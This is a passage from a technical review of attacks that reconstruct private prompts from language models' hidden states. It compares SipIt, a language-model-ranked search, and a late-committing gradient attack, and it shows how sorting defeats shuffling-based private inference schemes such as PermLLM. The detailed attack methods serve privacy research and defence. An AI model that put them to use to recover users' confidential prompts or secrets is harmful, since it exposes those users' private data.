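Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random strings of tokens. They ran everything on one A100, a data-centre graphics card.

| Method | Token accuracy | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt with gradients | 100% | 28 s |
| SipIt with random proposals ("brute force") | 100% | 3,890 s |
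| HardPrompts | 0% | 6,133 s |

Wen and colleagues designed HardPrompts, a gradient method, in 2023 to discover prompts that work well. It was not designed to return one particular prompt, so its score of zero is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

The comparison with brute force is more useful because only the proposal rule differs. Gradients made SipIt about 139 times faster, but the brute-force baseline looks slow. With GPT-2's vocabulary, random proposals need about 25,000 checks per position, or half a million per prompt, which works out at roughly 8 milliseconds per check. That is about what one would expect if the program ran its candidates one by one. A graphics card can run many short prompts at once, so an attacker could do brute force much faster, and the real advantage of the gradients is probably smaller.

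SipIt's times varied a lot, with a mean of 28 seconds and a standard deviation of 36. On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, although each check at deeper layers has to pass through more of the model. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that states from deeper layers may guide the search better, so it needs fewer steps.

In an independent test, Słowikowski and Majewski ran the released code on 100 ten-token web texts, again with GPT-2, and it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method, which optimises for longer and commits to a token only once, was much slower.

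### Did the 4-bit test involve any noise?

The second experiment used larger models with weights quantised to FP4, a 4-bit format. Nikolaou and colleagues present it as a test of the robustness theorem. They sampled 50 prompts of ten tokens each and recovered every token.

| Model | Vocabulary | Share of vocabulary tried | Candidates per token | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 0.19% | about 61 | 112 s |
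| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,255 | 0.21% | about 269 | 549 s |

This tests SipIt's tolerance of noise only if the states came from the quantised model and the attacker computed the candidates with the original weights. Even the correct token's candidate would then differ from the observed state, and SipIt would have had to overcome that error at every position. If the attacker ran the same quantised weights, there was no such error, because the attacker had the exact model that produced the states.

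Nikolaou and colleagues don't make clear whether the attacker used the original weights or the quantised ones. They write of hidden states "corrupted by FP4 weight quantization", which suggests that the attacker's weights differed from those that produced the states. But they also call the results inversion performance on quantised models, which suggests that the same quantised model was used for both steps. The second reading seems likelier, because rounding every weight to 4 bits disturbs the hidden states a good deal, and an attacker with the wrong weights would probably confuse at least a few similar tokens. Until someone repeats the test with an attacker who uses the original weights, it is safer to treat it as evidence that SipIt works on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and not as evidence that it withstands noise.

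The share of the vocabulary tried was nearly the same for both models, so the number of candidates tried grew about as fast as the vocabulary. Gradients seem to cut the work by a constant factor of several hundred without removing the dependence on $|V|$. This is weak evidence at most, because the test covered only two models and they differ in much else besides vocabulary size.

### Ranking candidates with a language model

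Five months before SipIt, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) described a search that goes through the vocabulary one position at a time. They presented their paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, at the ICML conference as *Hidden No More*. The search uses a language model instead of gradients to propose tokens. Given the tokens recovered so far, the model ranks the whole vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next, and the attacker checks the candidates in that order.

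The check uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. The attacker accepts the first candidate whose distance is within a threshold. If there is none, the attacker takes the token with the smallest distance, which covers a case that SipIt does not handle. The method has to score all tokens before committing to one only when no candidate passes the threshold, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that it always has to.

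Thomas and colleagues need a threshold even without added noise, because the same prompt can give slightly different states on two runs. The result of addition on a computer depends slightly on the order of the terms, and a graphics card doesn't always add in the same order. Differences in hardware add to this variation. The team tuned the threshold for each layer on 50 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.6 after layer 1 and 156 after layer 26, or about 0.00015 and 0.04 for each of the 4,096 numbers in a state. They think the larger values may reflect rounding errors that spread as they pass through the layers.

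The threshold did not let in too many wrong tokens. If two candidates had passed at each of 50 positions, there would have been about $10^{15}$ prompts to choose from. Thomas and colleagues tried to recover 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, all newer than the models' training data, from hidden states at six depths. They recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, at all six. On Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered every prompt up to layer 16 and 99.7% after layer 26. A few trials with more than 200 tokens went about as well.

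Most of the rare errors came from odd formatting, such as stray line breaks and hyphens, or from accidental repetitions like "the price price". In these cases, the language model ranked a wrong token ahead of the right one, and the search stopped at the wrong token because it fell within the threshold. The right token usually had a smaller distance, so a full search of the vocabulary would have found it. In terms of the robustness theorem, the threshold was too large for the gap at that position.

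### Speed, and text that is hard to guess

The ranking reduced the average number of checks per position from half the vocabulary to about 100. Thomas and colleagues report a speed-up of more than a thousandfold, which is right for Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but the figure is about 640-fold for Llama's 128,256. They made the search about 20 times faster again by computing the keys and values of the recovered prefix once and reusing them for every candidate. Together, these changes cut the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to around two minutes.

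Model size made little difference to the attack's speed. For 100-token prompts, an attack took an average of 69 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B and 124 seconds on Gemma-2-2B, whose vocabulary is twice as large. Gemma-2-27B also took 124 seconds with a threshold of 40, but 304 seconds with a threshold of 30. With a tight threshold, the attack sometimes rejects the right token and has to try all the others before choosing the nearest.

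On Llama-3.1-8B, the method of Thomas and colleagues takes about 0.7 seconds per token, while SipIt took about 55 seconds on the 4-bit version. The hardware and texts differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Most of the difference still seems to come from the time spent on each candidate, which is about 0.2 seconds for SipIt and less than 0.01 for Thomas and colleagues. SipIt has to compute a gradient for each new proposal, and it may also be recomputing the prefix.

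The language model, though, helps only if the prompt is predictable. If the prompt contains a random password or access key, the right token could be anywhere in the model's ranking, so the search at those positions is close to brute force. Gradient search uses information from the hidden state itself, so it doesn't depend on the text making sense. In a small test of this, SipIt recovered all ten random strings. An attacker could easily combine the two methods by using the language model first and switching to gradients after a few hundred failures.

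### Shuffled hidden states

Thomas and colleagues developed their attack to break a family of privacy schemes. Cryptographic methods can run a model on data that no single machine can read, but they are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, largely because of the model's non-linear steps. Three schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, save time by letting a machine see the hidden states in shuffled order. Their designers argued that nobody could undo the shuffling because there are too many possible orders. A vector of 1,000 numbers has about $10^{2567}$ possible orders, according to *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, an explanation by the same team (Pal, Choi and colleagues).

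The attacker doesn't have to search through those orders. Suppose first that the scheme shuffles the rows of $A$, so that the attacker doesn't know which state belongs to which position. Exactly one row depends on a single token, because only the first token has nothing before it. The attacker compares the hidden state of each one-token prompt with every row, keeps the token that matches and removes its row. One of the remaining rows depends only on the first token and the second, so the attacker can find the second token in the same way. Repeating this until no rows are left recovers both the prompt and the correct order of the rows.

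If the scheme leaves the rows in place but shuffles the numbers within each row, the attacker sorts the numbers in both the observed state and the candidate's state before comparing them. In an example from Pal and colleagues, (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3) both become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Sorting discards the order of the numbers, so it would fail in the toy model above, where the states for *a* and *b* at position 1, (4, 0) and (0, 4), both become (0, 4). But with thousands of numbers per state, two tokens almost never share a sorted list.

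PermLLM shuffles both ways at some steps, so the attacker sorts every row and compares each candidate with all the rows. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 prompts that Thomas and colleagues recovered perfectly.

| Layer | Gemma, not shuffled | Gemma, shuffled both ways | Llama, not shuffled | Llama, shuffled both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 98.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 97.8 |
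| 11 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 98.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 98.8 |
| 21 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 26 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.6 |

Shuffling alone thus protects only one or two prompts in a hundred, and even those leaked in part. Thomas and colleagues haven't broken a scheme that moves numbers freely both within and between rows. Shuffling also helps when combined with noise. Adding random noise to the input embeddings, too little to hurt Gemma's benchmark scores, reduced ROUGE-L to 0.07 or less on shuffled states, though they caution that a better attack might still succeed.

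### A state for every position, and the right weights

Both methods need the hidden state at every position. If the state at position $t$ is missing, the attacker has to guess tokens $t$ and $t+1$ together and check the pair against $A_{t+1}$. For Llama-3.1, there are about 16 billion such pairs. If ranking typically places the right token among the first 100, about 10,000 pairs would cover most cases, which is still feasible. But each further missing position in a row multiplies the number by 100, so a run of five missing states would require about $10^{12}$ combinations. An attacker who has only the last state of a long prompt can't use this approach. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this one state determines the prompt, but leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

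Thomas and colleagues propose a defence that uses this. *Cascade*, a scheme from Ritual, the company where they work, divides the prompt's positions among several machines so that none holds the full table of states. They report in *Hidden No More* that it withstands their own attack and earlier ones. By the estimate above, the protection should depend on the length of the gaps between the positions each machine sees, and on the machines not pooling their data.

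The attacker also needs the exact weights of the layers under attack. If the attacker's copy differs, even the right token produces a slightly wrong state, and this error uses up part of the same half-gap margin as any other noise. A client's private fine-tuning could cause such a mismatch.

Hiding part of the model isn't always enough. In STIP and Centaur, the server has only a shuffled copy of the weights and no embedding matrix. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models, including Gemma, use the same matrix for input and output, so the server already has the embeddings in shuffled form. For other models, it could collect embeddings from users' requests over time and work out which token each one stands for from how often it appears, as in solving a simple substitution cipher. This approach requires the sorted embeddings to be all different, and they checked that this holds for Gemma,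 Llama and Mistral models.

A newer scheme, AloePri, also tries to block this attack. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* describes a client that replaces each token with another according to a secret permutation of the vocabulary, and a server that runs a model whose weights have been transformed and had noise added. An attacker who recovers the tokens the server processed must therefore also find out which real tokens they replaced. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) considers a version of Thomas and colleagues' attack that uses sorting and nearest-neighbour matching to recover the permutation.

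## Converting an optimised vector into a token

A gradient search ends near a token's embedding but almost never exactly on it, so the attacker has to work out which token the vector stands for. The answer depends on how closely the embeddings are packed, how the attacker measures distance, and when in the search the attacker chooses the token.

### The region around each token

Nearest-neighbour projection picks the token whose embedding is closest to the vector. This divides the embedding space into regions called Voronoi cells, one for each token, containing the points closer to that token's embedding than to any other. Points on a boundary are equally close to two tokens' embeddings, but a search would hardly ever land on one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which uses the same projection to turn random vectors into prompts, gives a mild condition under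 which ties have probability zero.

Suppose the correct token is $v$, the search ends at $\hat e = E_v + r$, and the nearest other embedding is at distance $D$ from $E_v$. If the error $r$ is shorter than $D/2$, the projection always returns $v$, by the same argument as in SipIt's robustness theorem.

If the error is longer than $D/2$, its direction matters. Another token $u$ is closer than $v$ only if

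$$r \cdot \frac{E_u - E_v}{\lVert E_u - E_v \rVert} > \frac{\lVert E_u - E_v \rVert}{2},$$

which means that the error carries the vector more than halfway towards $u$.

A two-dimensional example has three tokens: "the" at (1.00, 0.10), "a" at (1.00, 0.16) and "Lisbon" at (−2, 3). The search makes an error of length 0.04 each time.

| Right token | Direction of error | Vector found | Distance to "the" | Distance to "a" | Projection |
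|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | up | (1.00, 0.14) | 0.04 | 0.02 | "a" |
| "the" | down | (1.00, 0.06) | 0.04 | 0.10 | "the" |
| "the" | right | (1.04, 0.10) | 0.04 | 0.07 | "the" |
| "a" | down | (1.00, 0.12) | 0.02 | 0.04 | "the" |
| "Lisbon" | any | near (−2, 3) | over 4 | over 4 | "Lisbon" |

The embeddings of "the" and "a" are 0.06 apart, so only errors below 0.03 are always harmless. An error of 0.04 turns "the" into "a" in about 23% of directions. "Lisbon" is more than 4 away from both and could withstand an error about fifty times as large in any direction.

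Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a random error is less likely to lead to the wrong token. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, a random error typically has only about 1/28 of its length in the direction of any particular neighbour. However, a search removes the errors that visibly change the hidden states, so the remaining ones aren't random and tend to lie in directions that the model's layers barely respond to. If two tokens differ mainly in such a direction, the search can easily return the wrong one.

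The spacing also varies between models. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins measured how far GPT-2's embeddings lie from their centroid, or average. In GPT-2 Small the mean distance was 3.39, and the tokens nearest the centroid, at about 1.53, were control characters and odd strings such as "quickShip". Strings like these appeared among the nearest neighbours of almost any token they looked up. A search in GPT-2 Small that ends far from every embedding may therefore return gibberish. In GPT-2 XL the odd strings were farthest from the centroid, and the nearest tokens were words and punctuation such as "It", "That" and the full stop. A failed search there might return an ordinary word, which is harder to recognise as a failure.

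### Measuring the distance

Papers on prompt inversion use several measures of how close a vector is to a token. L1 distance is less sensitive than Euclidean distance to one large difference in a single coordinate. For example, if a vector differs from one token by 0.3 in only one coordinate and from another token by 0.1 in each of four coordinates, the first token is nearer in L1 distance (0.3 against 0.4), but the second is nearer in Euclidean distance (0.2 against 0.3).

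*PANOPTICON* (Thornton, Pritom and Gupta, 2026) projects with cosine distance and notes that this is the same as finding the nearest neighbour after scaling every vector to length 1. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) chooses the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the optimised vector. GPT-2 also uses dot products in its last step, to score possible next tokens.

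The measures can disagree even in the small example above.

| Vector | L1 | Euclidean | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.10), exactly "the" | "the" | "the" | "the" | "a" |
| (2.00, 0.20), twice as long | "a" | "a" | "the" | "a" |

The dot product favours long embeddings, so it can return the wrong token even when the search has found the right vector exactly. The half-distance guarantee therefore doesn't hold for the dot product, but it does for L1 and Euclidean distance, and for cosine distance with errors measured as angles. Cosine distance is the better choice if the search gets directions right but lengths wrong, though it is poor at distinguishing tokens that differ mainly in length.

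Słowikowski and Majewski compared L1, cosine and dot product on GPT-2 Small. At positions where their attack chose the wrong token, L1 ranked the right one highest. They didn't test Euclidean distance, which SipIt and Qu et al. use, so it is unclear whether L1 would beat it.

### Projecting at every step

The attacker can project during the search or wait until it is over. Early methods for finding useful prompts projected after every gradient step and continued from the projected token:

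$$\hat e \leftarrow \operatorname{Proj}(\hat e - \gamma g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $\hat e$ and $\gamma$ the learning rate. This keeps the search on real tokens, but it can get stuck. Suppose the search is at "Lisbon" and each step moves the vector 0.5 towards "a". The boundary is about 2.07 away, so the projection returns "Lisbon", the next step starts from the same place, and nothing ever changes.

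In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) describe a similar difficulty with random search. A small random step from an embedding in a high-dimensional space often projects back to the same token, so they swapped whole tokens instead.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, solved the problem by keeping the continuous vector. Their method, PEZ, is the "HardPrompts" of SipIt's comparison. It starts from the embeddings of random tokens and repeats three operations:

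1. Project each vector to its nearest token, without overwriting the vector.
2. Run these tokens through the model and compute the gradient of the loss at their embeddings.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous vectors.

In symbols, the update is

$$\hat e \leftarrow \hat e - \gamma\, \nabla L(\operatorname{Proj}(\hat e)).$$

After the last step, PEZ projects once more and returns the tokens. In the example, the vector now moves 0.5 with each step, and its projection remains "Lisbon" until the fifth step, when the vector crosses the boundary. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of networks with binary weights, where the optimiser updates a continuous copy of the weights and the network runs on a rounded copy.

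Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find prompts that help GPT-2 Large classify text, and compared it with two methods that overwrite the vector at every step. On a news-topic task, PEZ reached 77.1% accuracy, while the other two reached 74.4% and 74.6%. On two sentiment tasks, the three methods performed almost equally well. PEZ's main practical advantage seems to be that it is less sensitive to the learning rate, which they had to set far higher for the other methods (1 to 10, against 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ).

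PEZ recovered nothing when Nikolaou and colleagues tried it on hidden states. This may be because it has a different purpose, but it may also be because it computes gradients only at real tokens. If all of those tokens are wrong, their gradients may not point towards the right ones, and PEZ gets no information from the space between tokens.

### Projecting once, at the end

ActInv instead optimises the vector freely and projects it to a token after the search ends. This approach works badly for ordinary prompt tuning. Freely optimised vectors reached 92.8% on the news task, far above any of the token prompts, but Wen and colleagues note that simply projecting such vectors to tokens loses much of their performance.

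Khashabi and colleagues showed that vectors can perform a task well and still project to unrelated text, such as a piece of computer code. They trained vectors to make GPT-2 Large solve a classification task, and added a penalty that kept the vectors close to an unrelated text. They tried 62 texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences, on five tasks. For sentiment in film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the projected tokens matched the unrelated text with an F1 of 98.1%.

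A single projection at the end can still work in prompt inversion. A classification task constrains the vectors very little, since any vectors that produce the right labels will do. An attacker with hidden states has $n \times d$ observed numbers for $n \times d$ unknown ones, so the vectors are much less free to vary. ActInv's results through five layers show that the search can end close enough to the right embeddings for one projection to be enough. The warning applies more to deep layers, where quite different input vectors may give almost the same states.

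However, projection can't make up for a poor search. Thornton and colleagues tested a simplified version of Qu and colleagues' attack that skipped most of the optimisation. Using hidden states from the last block of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they recovered 0.93% of tokens on 500 prompts by projecting to the nearest token, and 2.11% on 50 prompts with a local search among neighbouring tokens. They meant this as a rough probe for testing their dataset, not as a serious attack, so the results don't show how well a full search would do on this model.

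A more promising change is to keep several of the nearest tokens, called the candidate set, and run a discrete check on each. The search then only has to get the right token into this set. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker who checks the two nearest tokens would never confuse "the" with "a", regardless of the error's direction.

### One commitment per position

Słowikowski and Majewski studied this approach on the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small, with prompts of ten tokens. Like SipIt, their attack works from left to right, but it finishes the continuous search at each position before testing any tokens:

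1. Start with a vector of zeros or the embedding of a random token.
2. Place it after the tokens recovered so far, run the model, and compute the mean squared difference between the resulting state and the observed one.
3. Update the vector with Adam, and repeat until the difference falls below $10^{-4}$ or the step budget $K$ runs out.
4. Find the $C$ tokens nearest to the vector in L1 distance.
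5. Check them in order of distance, and commit to the first that reproduces the observed state within a tolerance.
6. If none does, commit to the nearest token anyway.

Ordinary Adam was unstable. The loss spiked early on, which could send the search in the wrong direction. Gradually lowering the learning rate from 0.05 and limiting the size of the gradients removed the spike. Starting from zeros or a real token worked better than starting from random numbers.

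They ran the attack with three settings, mostly on web text from a collection called C4. Similarity is again at the level of characters.

| Setting | Text | Prompts | Steps $K$ | Candidates $C$ | Exact match | Similarity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wikipedia | 100 | 600 | 100 | 10.0% | 0.711 | 11.1 |
| Fast | Web | 100 | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 0.800 | 9.7 |
| Baseline | Web | 450 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 0.918 | 15.4 |
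| High-accuracy | Web | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 0.994 | 27.5 |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider candidate set, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test fixed at 2,000 candidates, exact match rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000 steps. If the 84% holds for the larger sample, the extra steps account for about 17 of the 31 percentage points and the extra candidates for the other 14.

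They also describe most errors as near misses, saying that the right token usually ranks close to the top of the L1 list at the first wrong position. This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. As long as the prefix is correct, the right token reproduces the observed state almost perfectly, so it passes the check if the attacker tests it. With the baseline setting, a first error should therefore happen only when at least 2,000 tokens are closer to the vector than the right one. A token ranked 3,000th is a near miss only relative to the full vocabulary of 50,257. Perhaps the ranks come from runs with a smaller candidate set.

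A set of 10,000 candidates covers a fifth of the vocabulary, so the high-accuracy setting is partly a brute-force search. On a model as small as GPT-2 Small, checking the whole vocabulary might be faster. The model has about 85 million weights in its layers, so checking one candidate takes roughly 170 million operations if the attacker stores the keys and values of the prefix. Checking the whole vocabulary takes about 9 trillion operations, and the paper's RTX A6000 card can perform up to about 39 trillion per second. Even at a tenth of that speed, checking every token at a position would take about two seconds, and with exact hidden states it would always find the right one.

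### Which tokens go wrong

In the baseline run, Słowikowski and Majewski counted 542 wrong tokens across 450 prompts. The most frequent were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Names, technical terms and digits caused the fewest problems.

Their explanation is that common function words lie in a crowded part of the embedding space, where many embeddings point in nearly the same direction, like "the" and "a" in the two-dimensional example, but they don't report the distances between these embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins's measurements fit the explanation for GPT-2 XL, where such words cluster near the centroid, but in GPT-2 Small the tokens closest to the centroid are mostly odd strings and control characters.

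The error counts are weaker evidence than they look. "The", "and" and "of" are among the most common tokens in English, so they would head a list of errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. Of the 542 errors, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, a broader category that overlaps with the list of common words. In GPT-2's vocabulary, such tokens start nearly every word, including names as well as function words.

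Most of the errors may also be consequences of earlier ones. At an exact-match rate of 66.9%, about 149 of the 450 prompts contained an error, and each of these has only one first error. The other 393 or so errors came after the attack had chosen a wrong token, when even the right token no longer reproduces the observed state. Dividing the number of first errors at each token by the number of times the attack reached that token with a correct prefix would show which tokens are themselves hard to recover.

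Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random strings such as passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary language, but they tested only ordinary English. They could be right, since the attack uses no language model and gains nothing from predictable text. SODA, which has to work from output logits, recovered fewer random strings than ordinary sentences.

### Knowing when recovery has failed

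After choosing a token, the attacker can compute what Słowikowski and Majewski call the discrete loss, the mean squared difference between the hidden state that the token produces and the observed one. They kept a running total of this loss along each of 2,000 prompts. When the recovery was perfect, the total stayed around $10^{-11}$, which is rounding error. When it was not, the total jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising, ending about ten orders of magnitude higher than for perfect recoveries. An attacker can therefore tell which recoveries are correct, and where the others went wrong, without seeing the prompts.

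SipIt's discrete check also provides this signal, although they present it as an advantage of committing late and argue that SipIt gives it up by projecting at every step. SipIt compares a distance with its tolerance, and the discrete loss is the square of that distance divided by $d$. In GPT-2 Small, a loss of $10^{-11}$ corresponds to a distance of about 0.00009. With a small enough tolerance, the check therefore confirms each token that SipIt accepts, and if the whole vocabulary fails, the attacker knows that something is wrong with the states, the weights or the prefix.

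ActInv never checks its tokens, but an attacker using it could get the same failure signal afterwards by running the recovered prompt through the model once and comparing the states position by position. The first clear mismatch would mark the first error. The signal therefore comes from the discrete check and doesn't depend on when the attacker commits to a token.

Committing to a token late lets a researcher follow the whole continuous search, for example by tracking how the correct token's rank changes at each step. Tracking the rank is useful for studying the method but not for attacking an unknown prompt, because computing it requires knowing the correct token. SipIt's gradient rule also keeps a continuous vector, so a researcher could record the same measurements until SipIt stops.

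When no candidate passes the check, Słowikowski and Majewski's algorithm commits to the nearest one, even though the check has shown that it is wrong. An attacker could instead keep testing more distant tokens at that position. With exact states this would always succeed, and it would take extra time only at positions where all the initial candidates failed.

Both settings tried in the comparison with the released SipIt code were slower and less accurate on the same 100 web prompts.

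| Method | Exact match | Similarity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.0% | 0.929 | 17.8 |
| High-accuracy | 96.0% | 0.990 | 30.6 |
| SipIt | 100.0% | 1.000 | 0.65 |

SipIt was 27 times faster than the baseline and 47 times faster than the high-accuracy setting. The rank curves suggest that this is because SipIt stops as soon as a token passes its check. The late-committing attack continued until the continuous loss fell below its threshold or the steps ran out, even though the tokens it recovered correctly had typically reached the top of the list well before step 300. Słowikowski and Majewski propose projecting at intervals as a compromise, which should save much of the extra time, since a discrete check takes less compute than a gradient step.

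## What the injectivity theorem does and does not guarantee

A discrete check can confirm a token only if no other token gives the same hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues gave grounds for believing this condition holds by proving that transformer language models are almost surely injective. Fan and colleagues apply the same theorem to ActInv, which never checks a token, and conclude that ActInv "inherits the exact recovery guarantees". That conclusion doesn't follow, although ActInv often performs as if it had those guarantees.

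### The theorem

Take a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length $K$. Let $r(x; \theta)$ be the state after the last layer at the last position of prompt $x$, when the model has weights $\theta$. The theorem has three main premises:

- Every component is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials qualify, and so does the softmax.
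- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform distribution. Such a distribution gives probability zero to any set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a few points on a line or a curve in a plane.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, with learning rates between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one over the initial weights, $r(x; \theta) \neq r(x'; \theta)$ for all pairs of different prompts of up to $K$ tokens.

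This is a strong result because it concerns a single vector. The table $A$ of states at every position determines that vector, so different prompts must also give different tables. Nikolaou and colleagues note that Sutter and colleagues had already proved injectivity for the whole table in 2025, but only for an untrained model.

### Why collisions have probability zero

A toy model with one weight, $a$, shows the idea. Its three tokens have the embeddings 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and it turns an embedding $v$ into the state $v^3 - av$. Two tokens with embeddings $p$ and $q$ collide (get the same state) exactly when $a = p^2 + pq + q^2$. For these tokens, that happens only when $a$ is 1.75, 3.25 or 5.25. A weight drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being exactly one of these values.

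Analyticity matters here because an analytic function can't be constant on an interval unless it is constant everywhere. If the state were $\max(0, av)$ instead, the tokens 2 and 0.5 would both give 0 for every negative $a$, so they would collide for half of all possible weights.

For a real model, fix two prompts and define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(x; \theta) - r(x'; \theta) \rVert_2^2.$$

This is an analytic function of the weights, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues set the weights of all layers to zero, so that the last state is the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position. They then choose embeddings and position vectors that make the two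 last states differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, they use one attention head that attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the information there to the last position. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

Training could undo this by moving many different weights into the set where collisions happen. For example, with a loss of $\theta^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5, one step sends every $\theta$ to 0. A step can collapse a region of weights like this only where the determinant of its Jacobian, $\det(I - \eta \nabla^2 L)$, is zero. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla^2 L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

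The determinant is also analytic, so again one point where it is nonzero is enough. When all weights are zero, it equals $(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2)^d$, where $w$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution the model is learning to predict. This is positive because $\eta$ and $\lVert w \rVert_2$ are both below 1. So a step can move only a measure-zero set of weights into the collision set, and the same holds for any finite number of steps.

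### Where real models depart from the premises

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 model families and found all of them analytic. But seven of the 18, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models. Which feed-forward parts they use can change abruptly, so these models as a whole are not analytic and the proof as it stands doesn't cover them.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, on single examples or batches, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam. Nobody has extended the proof to Adam, though it seems unlikely that Adam would move the weights into such a thin set.

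The theorem assumes a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Injectivity can fail in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which instead use rotary embeddings. These rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but leave the values unchanged. If a prompt repeats one token, every position starts with the same vector, so attention averages identical values and gives the same result at every position. The feed-forward part also treats all positions alike. One copy of the token and five copies therefore produce exactly the same last state, whatever the weights.

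This exception disappears if the text starts with a marker, which Llama's tokeniser normally adds. The exception also doesn't affect an attacker who has the whole table $A$, because the number of rows reveals the prompt's length.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the theorem treats weights and states as real numbers, while computers store them with finite precision. A state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and a token carries about 17 bits. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, but beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible last states, so some prompts must have the same last state. The table $A$ does not have this limit, because each token adds another 65,536 bits.

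### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, the Pile (a mixed collection) and Python code, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if every number in the two states agreed to within about one part in 100,000, and found none. The table gives the smallest Euclidean distances. The two largest models had 4-bit weights.

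| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The closest pairs they inspected in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were nearly identical Python snippets, usually with an extra line break or two at the end of one. Their figures are not entirely consistent, since they give 1.274 elsewhere as the smallest last-layer distance for Llama-3.1-8B.

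For a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn to each prompt, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B. That figure is right for Gemma, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give only about 13 billion pairs in total. The test is still the most relevant one for SipIt, which has to tell apart tokens that follow the same prefix.

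They also tried to provoke collisions by giving the models 10,000 different Wikipedia passages, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The models predicted "dog" as the next token every time, but their last-layer states were clearly different, at least 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B.

Someone who sets the weights by hand can easily create a collision. If two tokens have identical embeddings, replacing one with the other doesn't change the hidden states at any layer, so no method can tell the tokens apart from those states. Random initialisation almost never produces such duplicates, but a developer who set the embeddings of several unused tokens to zero would create them.

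### Distinct states can still be too close

The theorem doesn't guarantee that states are far enough apart for an attacker to distinguish them despite rounding and other noise. If the difference between two states is spread evenly over their 4,096 numbers, the thresholds that Thomas and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B correspond to Euclidean distances of about 0.009 after layer 1 and 2.4 after layer 26. Both exceed the smallest distances for that model in the table, so an attacker using these thresholds couldn't always tell two prompts apart by their last states.

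Their attack rarely went wrong because it compares tokens after the same prefix, and those states seem to be farther apart. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest gap between the resulting states averaged 1.85 after the first layer and 4.64 after the last. With all 50,257 tokens, the gaps would be smaller.

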